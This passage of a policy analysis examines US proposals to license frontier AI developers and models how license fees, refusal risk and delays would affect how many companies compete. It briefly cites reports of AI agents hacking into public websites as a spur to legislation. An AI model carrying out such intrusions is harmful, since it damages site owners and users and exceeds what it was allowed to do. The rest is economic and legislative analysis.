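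The program has no fee and no exemption for small companies. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, which could destroy a new company but might be tolerable for one of the largest technology firms. The definition of a developer also includes anyone who substantially modifies a covered system, so a startup that heavily retrained a large open-weight model might have to join the program even if it had never trained a frontier model of its own.

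The senators postponed the question of licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that recommended standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", all based on the test results. The department would update the plan every year, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a new definition to change the threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

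This order addresses the objection by Anderljung and colleagues that the tests of 2023 were too immature to support a license. But it would leave the government without the power to stop a dangerous release while it learned how to judge one.

The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote almost a year later. The sponsors argued in a letter that AI agents hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

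### The calls of autumn 2026

The hacking incidents and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon led to many new proposals in September 2026, few of which used the word "license."

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its planned share sale reportedly warned investors of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. An opinion essay published in October by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called on Congress to bar frontier developers from going public without a federal license. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a license for their frontier work.

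The author's main reason comes from corporate law. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, which the author considers justified only if the company can pay for the harm it does to others. No one can pay for an existential catastrophe afterwards, so the government has to act beforehand. The author also wants it to act before the sale, because once pension funds owned the shares, millions of households would have a financial interest in opposing any slowdown. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, most of it under contracts it could not cancel, which would make pausing even harder.

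The license would require independent evaluation before deployment, government authority to pause training or release, and insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms." That last condition could be the hardest for a new company to meet. If the plausible harm is a catastrophe, insurance might be unavailable at any price, and only companies with very large reserves could use their own money instead. The essay points out that licensing did not destroy the drug, aviation or nuclear industries. But an industry can survive with very few new companies, so the comparison does not show how licensing would affect the number of developers.

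Some members of Congress wanted an agency to regulate AI, which might or might not issue licenses. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and airplanes, Hindustan Times reported. Both industries need government approval for their products or plants. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders argued that AI executives themselves admit they do not fully understand the technology, AP reported. A pause would stop a new company from training its first frontier model, while incumbents could presumably keep selling their existing models.

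Khanna also planned a bill with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A ban on unauthorized systems implies that someone can authorize them, so the bill would in effect require a license.

Others asked for strict standards without mentioning government permission. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations called for binding safety rules written by the government and mandatory independent audits, because voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for enforceable standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan,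 2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities, with independent examiners stationed inside the companies.

Hawley put more effort into liability, as he had suggested in May 2023. With Senator Chris Murphy, he announced a bill that would make developers liable for hacking by their AI agents if the developers knew the agents were capable of it and failed to install reasonable safeguards. He also opposed giving companies a role in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

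Senate leaders were negotiating something closer to a license. John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. No text had been published, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The blocking power would be a veto rather than a licensing requirement if developers could release their models unless the government stepped in. Negotiators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the developer had to satisfy the secretary before release, the two powers together would amount to a deployment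 license.

President Trump said that existing law gave the government adequate tools. *AI Tech Brief* reported that many senior Democrats privately preferred to hold back their legislative text on frontier AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House.

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A licensing bill would still need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The four Republican senators who backed licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024 were Hawley, Graham, Moran and Romney. Graham's proposal was to license online platforms, and Romney has since retired.

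## How many frontier developers are there, and what already limits the number?

Two companies were at the frontier of AI in September 2026 by a strict measure, and ten or more were by a loose one. At the end of 2023 there was one, or three by a looser measure. No American law required a license to train or release a model in those years. The number stayed small mostly because computing was expensive, and also because researchers and investors were hard to find.

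### Counting the companies

"Frontier developers" usually means OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank writes that these three have a clear lead, but that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also developing frontier models. The count is therefore either three or eight, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

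Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 1, 2026, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the top-scoring model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was still the only developer to have had it, because GPT-4 held first place for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and has typically kept its place for about seven weeks. By Epoch's scores, in eight of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model.

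A company can also stay close behind the leader without ever leading, and Epoch's scores can be used to count such companies. In the table below, a company is within nine months of the best model if its best model scores at least as high as every model that was already out nine months earlier.

| Distance from the best model | End of 2023 | September 1, 2026 | Companies in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
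| 3 months | 1 | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 6 months | 1 | 5 | The same, plus Google, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| 9 months | 1 | 8 | The same, plus xAI, DeepSeek, Meta |
| 12 months | No data | 10 | The same, plus Z.ai, Thinking Machines |

Three of the eight companies within nine months of the frontier are Chinese: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. How much of the Chinese industry counts as frontier therefore depends on whether the cutoff is six or nine months. An American license would apply most directly to the other five companies.

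DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish model weights. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models from January 2026 lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The lag was longer in hacking and other cyber skills, at six to seven months (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*).

These counts are approximate. Most recent scores could be off by two or three points either way, which is about two months of progress at the current pace. xAI missed the six-month cutoff by less than a tenth of a point. The index also has no scores for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, or for models that companies use only internally, so the true number may be higher.

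The nine-month count rose from one to nine by the end of 2024, fell to seven a year later and was eight in September 2026. Almost all the growth came in 2024, when many companies caught up with GPT-4, by then an old model. Since then, the companies included have changed more than the total. Mistral, Microsoft and Meta dropped out in 2025 and Moonshot joined, then Meta returned in 2026. Z.ai would have been an eighth company at the end of 2025 if the cutoff had fallen one day earlier.

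Counting developers by training compute gives a different list. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They came from 12 developers, of which only OpenAI, Google and the startup Inflection had announced such a model by the end of 2023. The 12 include the oil company Saudi Aramco, which few people would call a frontier developer. They don't include DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that even its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Alibaba would be the thirteenth developer if a speculative estimate for its Qwen3-Max model is right.

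California's law and several of the proposals in Congress use 10^26 instead. On the mid-2025 list, only xAI and (more speculatively) Anthropic have models estimated to reach that threshold. Epoch had no figures for several OpenAI and Google models that might also have reached it. A license with that threshold would have covered a handful of companies at most.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The 12 companies on the 2025 list could reach the lower figure by training about nine models each, so the forecast doesn't imply hundreds of developers. But as more models pass 10^25 FLOP, a count based on that threshold will move further from what most people mean by the frontier.

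### What it costs to compete

GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and the computers that serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

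The amount of hardware has grown just as fast. At the end of 2023, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two years later xAI, probably the smallest of the five big American laboratories, had the equivalent of about 615,000.

Following the leading developers costs much less than leading. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5, which came out almost six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 used about a tenth of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right. A follower can use published methods and better algorithms, and doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. This helps explain how Chinese developers stay close on far smaller budgets. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

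A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A developer can rent computing power instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, but the amount left to rent is limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used less than a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, but Google and Meta own much of the rest and train their own models. Demand is also growing faster than supply. By an informal estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it is growing three- or fourfold. A new developer would be bidding against customers with long contracts and large revenues.

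Data centers need electricity as well as chips. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost around $35 billion. At that price per gigawatt, 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $60 billion to build. Renting spreads the expense over years, but the owner has to trust the tenant to keep paying, which is hard for a startup to promise.

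The evidence on researchers is older. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek wrote in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that demand for people who could build frontier models far exceeded supply in 2023. Training a new researcher takes years, so an entrant has to hire from the leaders, and few people will move to a company that is further behind without a large raise. Vipra and Korinek cited a 2021 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents found it very difficult to hire AI data scientists. That survey covered businesses of every kind, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred or few thousand people who can build frontier models. Some researchers leave the leaders to start their own companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in 2025, and its first models were within a year of the frontier in 2026.

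All of this takes investors who can bear large losses. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion and its costs were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Most of the leading startups took money from large technology companies, which together spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026. Developers can also raise money on the stock market, as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai did when they went public in January 2026.

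### Companies that dropped out

Inflection, one of the first three companies to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, lasted only a few more months as a frontier developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then shifted its main business from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to companies. It had rich backers, including Microsoft and Nvidia, but little revenue to help pay for a larger training run.

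Adept, a startup that built models to operate software on a user's behalf, had not reached the frontier when Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team in June 2024. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for foundation models. Both developers had money and skilled people but faced costs that would keep growing.

xAI's case is different. It had been the only major independent developer to own most of the computers it used, according to Epoch AI, until the rocket company SpaceX acquired it. SpaceX has since rented some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. It also kept releasing Grok models, so the acquisition reduced the number of independent companies but not the number of frontier developers.

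Companies already drop out of frontier development or fall behind without a government refusing them a license, and most that drop out don't announce it. Databricks, Stability AI, Salesforce and Baichuan all have models from 2023 in Epoch AI's index and none from later years. Mistral still trains models, but its April 2026 model scored about as high as the best model of December 2024.

### Does the market tend toward monopoly?

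Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. Training is a large fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. A single model can also serve many industries with small changes, and two companies that train similar models duplicate the expense. Early entrants can secure scarce chips, data and researchers first. But Vipra and Korinek expected the leader to keep its position only by spending heavily on products, marketing and research.

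They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because a weaker model needs fewer chips and engineers with less specialized skills. They also allowed for a small group of leading companies instead of just one, which makes their prediction harder to refute.

Part of the natural monopoly argument has held up well, since only three companies have led in three and a half years despite enormous investment by others. But first place has moved from one company to another nine times, and OpenAI's early lead in customers did not let it pull away from its rivals. Anthropic's revenue was recently growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI. Smaller companies often grow faster, but in a natural monopoly the larger one should have had the advantage.

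The argument for natural monopoly may be weakest in its assumption that serving customers costs little. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion, or 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, on computing to answer customers' requests. OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between serving users and research. A company whose costs rise with its sales gains less from being large. As long as chips are scarce, no single company could serve the whole market, even if it had the best model. If serving becomes much cheaper and training keeps getting more expensive, the case for natural monopoly will be stronger than it was in 2026.

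The prediction about the rest of the market looks right. Epoch AI found that the number of models above 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, grew from 11 in 2020 to 81 by 2024. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by between nine and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Better chips and algorithms account for some of that, but sellers would have kept more of the savings if they had fewer competitors. Vipra and Korinek did not foresee how close behind the leader those competitors would be. A customer who can get a four-month-old model for much less money has a reason not to pay the leader's price, which limits how much the leader earns from being first.

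### How many there would be without a license

If no government requires a license, six to ten companies will most likely be no more than nine months behind the best model through 2028, with two to four of them competing for first place. Three to six of the total would probably be American. The main reason to expect this is that the count has stayed between seven and nine at the end of every year since 2024 and in September 2026, while the leaders' spending on computing has tripled or quadrupled every year.

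That spending could still reduce the number of frontier developers. If OpenAI's computing budget continued to triple, it would reach $450 billion in 2028, not far below the large technology companies' combined investment in early 2026. Either the growth will slow or very few companies will be able to match it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that computing use will become concentrated in the leading companies. But more efficient training could let followers keep up on much smaller budgets, as Moonshot did, and if the leaders slowed down, the others would have time to catch up.

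The estimate uses less than three years of data, starting when other companies first caught up with GPT-4, and one merger or failed model changes the count by more than a tenth. The estimate also depends on policies other than licensing, such as American export controls, which limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. A change in those controls could move several developers across the nine-month line in either direction.

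## How would a license change the number of developers?

A license adds to the fixed cost of being a frontier developer, and a market supports fewer companies when fixed costs are higher. The size of the drop depends on how large the license cost is compared with the cost of training. In a standard economic model, fees and paperwork on the scale of the published estimates would almost never reduce the number of frontier developers. But a new developer might stay out if the regulator could refuse the license after training, or if the company had to wait a couple of months longer than its rivals.

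### A model of entry

In the Cournot model of competition, companies with identical products each decide how much to sell, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all of it.

Let the price of one unit be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total number of units that all the companies sell, a is the price at which customers would buy nothing, and b is how far the price falls with each additional unit sold. For AI models, a unit could be a million words of output. Each of the n companies pays c to produce a unit, mostly for computing, and F for everything that doesn't depend on sales, mostly research and training.

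A company that sells q units earns (P − c)q − F. Selling one more unit brings in P − c, but it also lowers the price of the company's other units by b each, so the company stops expanding when P − c = bq. If n companies all do this, then Q = nq, and putting that into the demand equation gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The margin on each unit, P − c, is (a − c)/(n + 1). Each company's profit is the margin times the quantity, minus the fixed cost:

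(a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) − F

The part before the minus sign is the company's gross profit. New companies enter as long as they expect their gross profit to cover F. Entry stops when profit reaches zero, which gives

n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bF)

The result is rarely a whole number, so n must be rounded down. If a license costs each company L, the fixed cost rises to F + L, which multiplies n + 1 by √(F/(F + L)). A license that doubled the fixed cost would lower n + 1 by only 29%, because each company that leaves lets the others sell to more customers at a higher price.

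In a market where n + 1 = 6.5 before any license, n is 5.5, so five companies can survive. Each earns a gross profit of (6.5/6)² × F, or about 1.17F. If a sixth entered, each would earn only about 0.86F, and all six would lose money. With five companies, each one's gross profit exceeds F by about 17%, so the fifth company leaves only if L is more than about 17% of F. The remaining four would then earn 1.69F each, so the fourth leaves only if L is more than 69% of F.

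These thresholds depend on the starting value of n + 1. If it had been 6.01, a license costing 0.4% of F would have been enough to remove the fifth company, but at 6.99 the license would have had to cost almost 36% of F. Nobody knows where the real market lies between two whole numbers. If every value from 6 to 7 is equally likely, a license costing 2% of F has about a 6% chance of removing a company, and one costing 10% of F has about a 29% chance.

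The economic model doesn't determine which company would be missing. In practice, it would often be an entrant that decided not to start, because incumbents have already paid for the AI models they sell. But incumbents have to decide again whether to pay for each new generation, because most of the fixed cost, F, recurs.

A small compliance bill can be a poor guide to a rule's effects, as research on the American cement industry shows. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study in which the economist Stephen Ryan used data on every US cement plant from 1980 to 1998. He estimated how cement companies' costs changed after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, then simulated the industry without the amendments. Long-run changes in which companies compete can cost far more than compliance itself. Cement markets are local and, like frontier AI, have few companies,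 but a cement plant lasts for decades, while an AI model may be out of date within a year.

### The same cost for a smaller company

Frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A $20 million license would add 2% to F for a company whose F is $1 billion, and 20% for a company that can build its model for $100 million. If a market of these lower-cost companies started at n + 1 = 6.5, the license would remove the fifth company whenever F was below about $115 million.

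Over time, a fixed license cost becomes a smaller share of leading developers' costs and a larger share of followers' costs. Epoch AI estimated the training costs of 45 frontier models and found that they grew by a factor of 2.4 per year. At that rate, the cost of a frontier training run would rise from $1 billion to $5.8 billion in two years, and a $20 million license cost would fall from 2% of the training cost to about 0.35%.

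Matching an existing model's capability gets cheaper over time. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected in 2024 that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold within five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that matched today's $1 billion model two years from now would spend about $63 million on training, and the $20 million license would add 32% to that cost. A license requirement fixed at today's level of capability would therefore burden followers more every year. A threshold that rises with the frontier avoids this, but it also exempts models as capable as those the government once thought dangerous enough to license.

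Complying with a license might get cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI (2026) expects AI to reduce the cost of some compliance tasks and suggests that lawmakers write rules that take effect only when AI can do most of that work. It argues that this would reduce the advantage of large firms, which can bear compliance costs more easily than startups. The proposal would help with reports and documentation, but would do less to shorten licensing delays or reduce the cost of securing buildings.

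### Published estimates of compliance cost

The available cost estimates are for requirements less strict than a license. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, published the most detailed one in 2023. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. The draft required developers to test for risks with independent experts, prepare technical documentation and set up a quality management system before releasing a model.

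For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the analysis assumes that five extra employees test the model for three months at San Francisco salaries, which costs about €360,000. Outside evaluation adds about €100,000, and documentation and quality management add another €360,000. The total is a little over €800,000, or 1.34% of the €61 million it costs to build the model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, compliance costs about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion. Relative to investment, compliance therefore costs the smaller developer 19 times as much.

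Both figures are probably too low for a license. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used its results to argue that they wouldn't hinder innovation. It also counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, which makes compliance look small in comparison. For GPT-4, it estimated about €1 million for compliance and €457 million for the investment, a share of 0.22%. As a share of the $100 million or more that GPT-4's training reportedly cost, compliance would have been closer to 1%. Neither correcting for this nor multiplying the €1.4 million by ten would remove a company from the five-company market.

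There is an American estimate for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, which would not have required anyone to get permission to train or release a model. Companies would have had to report to the government every quarter on large training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2024). A company that stopped such work would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports showing no changes.

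The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across the industry, or 333 hours per company if 15 had to report, the most it expected (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). Trade groups objected that this was far too low. The chief executive of a payments company estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, which is still less than 0.1% of a $1 billion fixed cost. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. The chatbots' figures are weak evidence, but the official ones aren't much better. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal audit that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

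Security could cost far more than testing and reporting. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's plan for protecting AI systems from the most capable foreign governments, estimates that full-scale data centers at the highest of five security levels would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wants the government to own these data centers and doesn't propose making them a condition of a license. If a license did require one, and each company had to pay $20 billion for its own, that would exceed most companies' entire fixed cost.

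The table applies these estimates to the market that supports five companies when no license is required. It includes the secure data center twice. The table uses a fixed cost of $25 billion, about half of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026, because OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and users in 2025.

| Requirement | Source | License cost (L) | Fixed cost (F) | L as a share of F | n + 1 | Companies left |
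|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | Any | 0 | 6.50 | 5 |
| Draft EU duties, model of 10^26 FLOP | The Future Society | €1.4 million | €2 billion | 0.07% | 6.50 | 5 |
| Draft EU duties, model of 10^24 FLOP | The Future Society | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% | 6.46 | 5 |
| US quarterly reports, highest estimate | Rinehart | $0.8 million | $1 billion | 0.08% | 6.50 | 5 |
| Highest-security data center | Nevo | $20 billion | $25 billion | 80% | 4.84 | 3 |
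| Highest-security data center | Nevo | $20 billion | $1 billion | 2,000% | 1.42 | 0 |

The last two rows overstate the effect. A data center serves several generations of models, and the company would have needed some data center anyway, so only the difference in price counts toward L. Companies could also share a secure facility or rent space in one. But even a tenth of the $20 billion, or $2 billion, would be twice the fixed cost of a $1 billion developer. A license's effect on the number of developers therefore depends much more on its security standard than on its testing or reporting requirements.

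### The risk of refusal

Now suppose that paying L no longer guarantees a license, and that the regulator refuses one application in five. Let F be $1 billion, L be $20 million, and V be the gross profit a company expects if it can release its model. Without a license requirement, training the model is worthwhile when V is at least $1 billion.

Under a deployment license, the company pays $1.02 billion for training and the application before it learns whether it will get the license. It has an 80% chance of collecting V, so V must be at least $1.275 billion for 0.8V to cover what it spent.

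Under a development license, a company that is refused loses only the $20 million fee, because it hasn't trained the model yet. It has an 80% chance of approval, in which case it earns V minus $1 billion. For 0.8(V − $1 billion) to cover the $20 million, V must be at least $1.025 billion. This raises the minimum V for entry by 2.5%, compared with 27.5% when the same fee and chance of refusal apply after training.

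The difference can decide whether a fifth company enters. Suppose four incumbents already have their licenses. In the example with n + 1 = 6.5, the fifth company would expect a gross profit of about $1.17 billion. It would apply for a development license at almost any risk of refusal, though the regulator would still turn it away one time in five. That same one-in-five risk would stop it from training a model that still needed a deployment license, as would any risk above about 13%.

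The result changes if incumbents face the same risk as the entrant. When the regulator refuses one company, the others face less competition and earn more, and companies will consider this when deciding whether to train. If every applicant for a deployment license has an independent 20% chance of refusal, six companies train and apply in the model, and on average 4.8 of them get a license. That is almost the same number as without licensing, though the industry pays for an extra training run. Refusal risk therefore reduces the number of developers most when it falls mainly on newcomers. A company license that lasts for years would put most of the risk on newcomers, because incumbents would seldom have to reapply.

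A refused company might also recover some of its money by fixing the model and applying again, selling it in another country or using it internally. If it recovered half the cost of training, V would need to be only $1.15 billion and the fifth company would enter after all. The Future Society assumes that 90% of the largest models fail their first outside evaluation, but that every model passes the second. Such a refusal delays the company and adds a second evaluation fee, but most of the training investment keeps its value.

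A proposal can also combine the two kinds of license, as Altman's did in 2023. If each application costs $10 million and carries a 20% risk of refusal, V must be about $1.28 billion, only slightly more than with a deployment license alone. But a regulator that has examined a company's plans before training could tell the company what requirements the finished model must meet. If this guidance lowered the risk of refusal at deployment to 5%, V would need to be only about $1.08 billion, and the fifth company would enter. A development license can therefore make entry easier when a deployment license will be required anyway, as long as the regulator keeps to its earlier guidance.

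An early decision helps a company less if it has already signed contracts for chips and power. If it can't get out of them, it has committed part of F before the regulator decides.

### Waiting for a decision

A company still has to pay its staff while it waits for a license. The Future Society estimates that the labor needed to develop a model like GPT-4 costs about €41 million a year. Three months of those salaries come to about €10 million, ten times The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance for such a model. The company could recover part of the loss by having its staff work on the next model in the meantime.

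The estimated cost of 0.07% of the investment also leaves out the sales a company would miss while its model is being tested. The estimate assumes that an outside evaluation of a model at 10^26 FLOP lasts three months, and that nine in ten such models need a second one. If a company couldn't release the model until it passed, and didn't start the evaluation before training ended, the average wait would be 5.7 months.

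A model also loses value as better ones appear. The median leader on Epoch AI's index stays on top for about seven weeks, so if a model that would have taken the lead had to wait that long for release, another model would already have passed it about half the time. Since GPT-4, no model has led for more than 98 days. These figures overstate the pace of competition, though, because Epoch AI counts even tiny improvements as a change of lead.

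A company that doesn't expect to lead loses ground more gradually. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-week wait would set the company back just under two points, which is within the margin of error for most models. A three-month wait would set it back 3.5 points. In September 2026, a three-month wait would have put xAI and Meta more than nine months behind the frontier if nobody else had waited.

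If an AI model earns its gross profit evenly over one year, the fifth company in the example can bear a delay of just under seven weeks. It would lose about 13% of that profit and still cover the cost of training and its $20 million license.

Equal delays do much less harm. If every developer waits three months, each new model arrives three months late, but so does the model that will replace it. The main cost is then interest on the money already spent. Newcomers would still suffer more, since they have no earlier models to sell. A regulator may also take longer with a first-time applicant whose methods it doesn't know.

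Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag behind closed ones by an average of four months. If a licensing law couldn't keep people from downloading foreign open-weight models, which could be released without waiting for a license, a new closed model delayed four months by licensing might be no better than what anyone could download. This competition would affect the leading developers least, because they start further ahead.

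### Discretion and the cost of capital

A company can plan for a known 20% risk of refusal, but it has to guess the risk when the law lets officials decide case by case what is safe enough. If the true risk is 40% instead of 20%, the V required under a deployment license rises from $1.275 billion to $1.7 billion, while under a development license it rises only from $1.025 billion to about $1.033 billion. Vague standards therefore do far more harm when the review comes after training. Incumbents can guess better than entrants because they have been through the process and know the officials.

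Discretion also lets a regulator raise the standard after a company has spent its money. A public list of tests with fixed pass marks would prevent most of that. But the tests for dangerous capabilities are still changing, and a regulator that had to follow an old list might approve a dangerous model.

An entrant usually needs outside investors, who must accept these risks too. Suppose they want a 20% annual return on money tied up for two years. If the licensing risk raises that to 30%, the company must promise them about 17% more at the end, which would use up the fifth company's entire cushion. This can happen even if the regulator never refuses a license. A large technology company would be less affected because it can pay for training out of its other profits.

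Investors often spread their money over several companies, so a risk to only one company may not worry them much. They would worry more about a regulator that became stricter with the whole industry. It is unknown whether a license would raise the cost of capital by ten points or by one. The example shows only that a change too small to appear in any estimate of compliance cost could matter more than the fees.

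### How a license could help an entrant

A license could also raise V. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders can't reliably verify leading developers' safety and security claims. A bank or hospital that can't check those claims may choose a supplier it already knows, which favors incumbents even when a new company's model is just as safe. If both companies hold the same license, the buyer has less reason to avoid the new one.

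The gain wouldn't need to be large to offset the cost of a license. In the model, n + 1 rises in proportion to a − c, the most that customers would pay above cost, but falls only with the square root of the fixed cost, F. If the license made customers willing to pay more and so raised a − c by 1%, that would offset a license cost of 2% of F. A rise of just over 8% would offset the 17% increase in F that removes the fifth company. The Future Society makes the related argument that compliance is an investment because it improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers.

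Clear standards also lower the risk of refusal. A company that can run the official tests on its own models will know before it applies whether it is likely to pass. With a 5% chance of refusal, the deployment license in the example would require V of about $1.07 billion, low enough for the fifth company to enter. Investors might also prefer a market with a known standard to one with no standard, where the government could intervene at any time.

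A voluntary certificate could provide much of this benefit without making uncertified models unlawful. A compulsory license would do more only if customers trusted it more or if developers refused voluntary audits. The benefit would be small for companies that sell mainly to consumers, who may care more about price and quality than about a certificate. It would probably be greatest for a new company with a good model, no track record and business customers, provided the standard was precise and the decision was quick.

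### Where the model breaks down

The model's largest simplification is that all the companies are alike. Real developers have different costs and sell AI models of different quality, so an extra cost doesn't threaten them all equally. The leader's profit may be many times larger than L, while a follower barely covers its costs. The model's average can then understate the risk to followers, because a license that costs 2% of the leader's training budget could cost 20% of a follower's and take its whole profit.

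A license's effect also depends on how companies compete. In the Cournot model, companies don't cut prices down to the cost of producing another unit. If two companies sold identical models and each could serve everyone, they would undercut each other until neither could pay for training. Only one company could then survive even without a license requirement, and a license would not change the number of developers unless it cost more than a monopolist could earn. Scarce chips and real differences between models keep frontier AI away from that extreme. But prices for older capabilities have fallen very fast, so companies behind the frontier may have less profit to absorb the cost of a license than the Cournot model implies.

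A market with fewer developers isn't always less efficient. *A Strategic Freight Market Model for Liner Shipping* (2026) cites a 1986 result by the economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston, who showed that free entry needn't produce the efficient number of firms. A new company pays the fixed cost again and takes some of its sales from existing companies, so its profit can be larger than its benefit to the public. A license that kept such a company out could save society money overall, though customers would still pay higher prices.

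Government money lets a company enter the market without expecting a profit. A state that wants its own frontier model for prestige or defense can pay F and L regardless of V. The cost of the license then hardly matters to the company, but being refused one still does, because even a subsidized company can't lawfully release its model without a license. Technology companies can also train models without expecting a profit from them, in order to protect another business such as search or advertising.

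Private investors can also accept losses for years, as Anthropic's did in 2025, when its costs were about twice its revenue. The model still applies if they expect profits later, but then V depends mostly on what they believe about a distant market. A $20 million license, or even a 20% risk of refusal, won't deter investors who think the market will be worth trillions of dollars. If they lose that confidence, more companies could drop out than any estimate of compliance costs would explain.

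## Would licensing have protected the companies that asked for it?

A license would probably have protected OpenAI from some new competitors, but not from Google or Anthropic, the two companies that later took first place from it. Critics of licensing in 2023 often claimed that the large developers wanted protection, that a license would provide it, and that the protection would be large. These claims need to be judged separately, because the developers could have supported licensing for honest reasons and still profited from it, or sought protection from rivals and failed to get it.

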